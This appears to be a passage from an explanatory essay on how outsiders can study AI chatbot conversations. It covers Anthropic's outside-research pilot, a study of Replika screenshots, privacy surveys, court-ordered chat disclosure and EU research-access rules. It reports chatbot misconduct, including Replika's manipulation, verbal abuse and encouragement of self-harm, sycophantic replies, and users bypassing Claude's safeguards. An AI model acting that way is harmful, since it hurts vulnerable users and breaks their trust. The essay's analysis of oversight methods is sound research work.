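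In October 2025, OpenAI published an estimate that about 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI counted people, whereas Sharma and colleagues counted conversations, so nobody can tell from the two figures which company's users are in more distress.

### Outsiders choose the questions

For all these reports, the company chose the questions and drew the sample. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes how the company let three outside groups choose their own questions in the spring of 2026. The groups were from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each received results from about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic could review their work for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and anything that might help people misuse Claude,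 but it couldn't stop them from publishing embarrassing findings. The company believes this was the first public research of its kind on an AI company's own usage data.

The Stanford group found that more than half of the conversations involved tasks that affect other people or are hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such tasks for themselves. The Oxford group's early results linked Claude's refusals and disagreements to pushback from users. METR began estimating how much time Claude saves programmers, a question close to one Anthropic's economists were already studying.

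METR's study was the closest of the three to an independent replication, but METR used Anthropic's tool on data that Anthropic had sampled, and it hadn't finished when Anthropic published its account. None of the groups repeated the studies of flattery or distorted beliefs.

The outside groups also worked under tighter limits than Anthropic's staff, who can spend weeks rewording a question and looking at the results. The outside groups had to test their questions on WildChat, because Anthropic would have needed a new privacy review for every attempt on Claude conversations. Some questions that worked well on WildChat's casual chats gave misleading results on Claude's. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) says the company withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading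 descriptions.

Anthropic also removed or edited groups of conversations that showed how users had got around Claude's safeguards. These made up 3% to 4.3% of the conversations in each study. Publishing them could have shown others how to misuse Claude, but someone studying whether the safeguards work would want to see them, and outsiders have to rely on the company's account of what they contained.

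According to the appendix, one weakness of the tool is that Claude, when asked what went wrong in each conversation, will find something wrong even in a good one. It may describe ordinary agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic therefore advises against using these descriptions to estimate how common a harm is, and recommends classifiers with fixed categories instead. The studies of flattery and distorted beliefs did use classifiers, so the warning doesn't apply to their main figures.

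According to the appendix, Anthropic's original tests measured how well Clio identified topics, so its 94% accuracy doesn't show how well it judges Claude's behaviour. Recognising that a conversation is about a wedding is much easier than judging whether Claude was too kind to a user about missing it. For the study of flattery, staff checked a few of the judgements by hand, using only conversations that users had shared through the feedback button.

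Anthropic gave specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the pilot's results. They couldn't identify anyone, though they linked one group of conversations to a popular piece of open-source software. Outsiders have not tested whether the published descriptions are accurate.

### Screenshots from r/replika

When users post excerpts from their chats, other people can read and judge them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected six years of posts, up to March 2023, for *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*. The posts came from r/replika, a Reddit forum for users of the companion chatbot Replika, where many users had shared screenshots of their chats. The researchers extracted the text with software and told the speakers apart by which side of the screen the words were on. This gave them 35,390 excerpts, each with the user's own comments, from 10,149 users.

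They found harmful behaviour by the chatbot in 10,371 excerpts and sorted it into six categories, including harassment, verbal abuse and encouragement of self-harm. One category, which they call relational transgression, covers ways a partner can hurt someone, such as manipulation or infidelity. A tester who thought of Replika as software might never have looked for infidelity. Users also described in their comments how they felt about what the chatbot had said, which a company would have to infer with a classifier.

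The harmful excerpts made up 29.3% of the total, but we can infer very little from that about how often Replika harmed people, because users chose what to post. If 1% of all exchanges were harmful, users would have had to post them about 41 times as readily as the others to reach 29.3%. If 10% were harmful, they would have had to post them about four times as readily. The true rate could even be 50% if people were too embarrassed to post most of the harmful exchanges. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the excerpts don't represent everyday use.

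Like any screenshot, a short excerpt also leaves out what led up to it. That can make the chatbot look worse than it was, or better, as when an innocent-looking reply is the last step in months of manipulation.

### Would people share their chats?

Researchers need ordinary users to share ordinary conversations to get a more representative sample. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users in 2025, and 82% called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. Respondents considered them more sensitive than emails but less sensitive than texts or phone calls. Even so, 47% had asked ChatGPT about health or wellness, and 35% about their finances.

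Each participant read 30 short scenarios in which someone had shared their ChatGPT conversations, and rated on a scale from 0 to 100 how appropriate this was. The scenarios varied who received the conversations, why, and with what protections. Only three protections made a detectable difference to these ratings:

| What the scenario said | Effect on the rating |
|---|---|
| The user didn't know about the data collection, compared with being asked for consent | −4.2 points |
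| Personal details were left in | −2.0 points |
| The conversations were not anonymous | −1.4 points |

Surprisingly, people found it about as acceptable to be told about the collection as to be asked for consent. It also made no detectable difference whether the conversations went to a university researcher or an insurance company, or whether the purpose was to study AI's risks or to personalise advertising. Researchers probably shouldn't expect people to trust them more than a business.

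The effects were also small. The estimated rating was about 34 with none of the three protections and about 41 with all of them, still on the disapproving side of the neutral point, 50. Anonymity and consent may be necessary for sharing conversations, but they didn't persuade most people to approve of it.

This doesn't mean that most people would refuse to donate. The scenarios said users had been asked for consent, but never that they had agreed. Someone may dislike a stranger receiving her chats and still be happy to give some to a project she cares about. The participants were also younger and more educated than Americans in general, and they were judging imaginary situations.

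WildChat is better evidence of what people will do, since its users agreed to let researchers collect their chats in return for free access. But they agreed before they started typing, so they could take their more private questions to another service. Asking people to donate an existing history is a bigger request. Claude's users also share a conversation with Anthropic whenever they press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, though some may be thinking only about the rating.

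People may decide more carefully what to share when the screen shows them what their messages reveal. Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use to Support Meaningful Agency in Privacy*, watched ten computer science students complete tasks with an imitation of ChatGPT. The students showed limited concern for privacy until a panel pointed out names, addresses and other details in their messages. They then began removing or disguising some of these. The sample was very small, and the details came from the exercise rather than the students' own lives. A donation scheme could still show people the personal details in their chats before they donate them.

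### What people lose when others can read

There are good reasons to keep AI conversations private, even if secrecy makes some faults harder to find. A woman planning to leave a violent partner may be in danger if he finds out. A teenager who doubts his parents' religion may want to think it through before anyone in his community hears about it. If they expect other people to read their chats, they may leave out the facts that matter most, and the assistant will give worse advice.

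Public forums can also be cruel, because members who watch closely enough to catch a moderator's mistake can also punish one another for being unusual. The people with AI companions who avoided Reddit for fear of harassment were being sensible. Ostrom's farmers could watch one another at the canal without learning about private matters such as one another's marriages, which are often the first thing a reader would learn from a stranger's AI chats.

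The Meta AI app, launched in April 2025, had a public feed called Discover, where people could publish their chats. Users had to choose to post, but by June journalists were finding medical questions, home addresses and legal troubles there, sometimes under people's real names. Many users evidently hadn't understood that strangers could read their chats. Meta later added a clearer warning.

The Discover feed let people see how Meta's assistant answered others, but they couldn't learn much about its norms because people had posted the chats either to show off or by accident. The people whose chats appeared there bore nearly all of the harm. ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had chosen to share, had a similar problem. *Understanding Privacy Norms* reports that ShareGPT's owners withdrew it because it contained social security numbers and other personal details.

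Courts can expose conversations without any action by the user. In the copyright case that the *New York Times* and other publishers brought against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company in May 2025 to keep chats that it would otherwise have deleted. That duty ended in September, but in November the court ordered OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that almost all of the conversations were irrelevant to the case. A higher-ranking judge upheld the order in January 2026.

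These 20 million conversations were a random sample, which makes them far more representative than anything on Reddit. But the lawyers wanted to know whether ChatGPT had reproduced news articles, and a protective order restricts who can read the chats and for what purpose. The public learned hardly anything about how ChatGPT treats people, even though the users lost some privacy. Readers learned much more from a few conversations in the suicide lawsuits described earlier, because the families had chosen to make them public.

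Users may also have less privacy now than they think. *Tracking Conversations* tested 20 chatbots with the prompt "pregnancy test near me". Three, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, sent readable text from both sides of the conversation to a Microsoft service that records what happens on a web page. Fifteen sent other companies the chat's web address or an identifier for it, which usually doesn't reveal the text but can help a company link other information to the chat. Private modes, where available, greatly reduced this tracking.

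An advertising or analytics firm may receive information about a conversation that no independent researcher can study. Keeping researchers out does not stop that sharing. A company that refuses outside scrutiny on privacy grounds should at least name the outside firms that already receive its users' data.

### Letting some people look

There are several ways to give outsiders partial access to chats without publishing them. One is to let approved researchers request data under strict conditions, as the EU's Digital Services Act already does for the largest platforms and search engines. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and show that they can protect the data. They apply to a national regulator, which can require the company to provide data for studying risks to society. Detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025.

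The European Commission brought ChatGPT under this regime on 31 August 2026 by designating it a very large online search engine. *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (Slaughter and May, 2026) gives January 2027 as the deadline for compliance. The designation partly settles whether the Act covers chatbots, but *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that many details remain open.

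It is unclear whether researchers could obtain conversations in which ChatGPT gives advice without searching the web. According to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026), the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it responds to people's prompts, including by searching. That description seems broad enough to include advice about a quarrel. But a regulator would still have to weigh a request for such conversations against data protection law, and OpenAI could object that sharing them would reveal trade secrets or weaken security.

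The regime also applies only to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, so a smaller companion chatbot could escape these duties even if it did more harm to each user. The United States appears to have no comparable federal right of access. Anthropic's pilot relied on contracts that the company offered to groups it already knew and trusted, and the company can decide whether to offer more.

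People could also donate their chats without waiting for companies or regulators. EU law gives them a right to a copy of their personal data, and the main assistants let users download their histories. If researchers paid a panel of 5,000 people who each had 20 conversations a week, they would collect 100,000 conversations in a week. A fault that occurs in 0.8% of chats would appear about 800 times, and even a problem as rare as the severe cases in *Who's in Charge?* would appear about 76 times.

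Those calculations assume that the people who agree to take part resemble the people who refuse. If the users with the most troubling conversations are the most reluctant to share them, the panel will underestimate the problem, and recruiting 50,000 people instead of 5,000 won't fix that. A donated chat may also describe a friend or a spouse who didn't consent to the donation.

The third possibility is to leave the private conversations with the company and have an independent auditor check its figures there. The auditor could draw the sample herself, so that the company couldn't leave out a week with bad results. She could also add a few hundred invented conversations with known faults and see how many the classifier caught. If it caught 60 of every 100 invented cases of flattery, the published rate would probably be too low, provided the invented cases resembled real ones.

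No law appears to require such a check of an AI company's reports on flattery or harm. ChatGPT's new status in the EU brings a yearly independent audit, but the auditor assesses whether OpenAI complies with the Digital Services Act, not whether ChatGPT follows the Model Spec. For the pilot, Anthropic invited outside specialists to test its privacy protections, and it could invite others to test the classifier's accuracy. They would need to read some real conversations as well as invented ones. If they could read only those that users had agreed to release, they would have to guess how well the classifier handles the conversations people most want to keep private.
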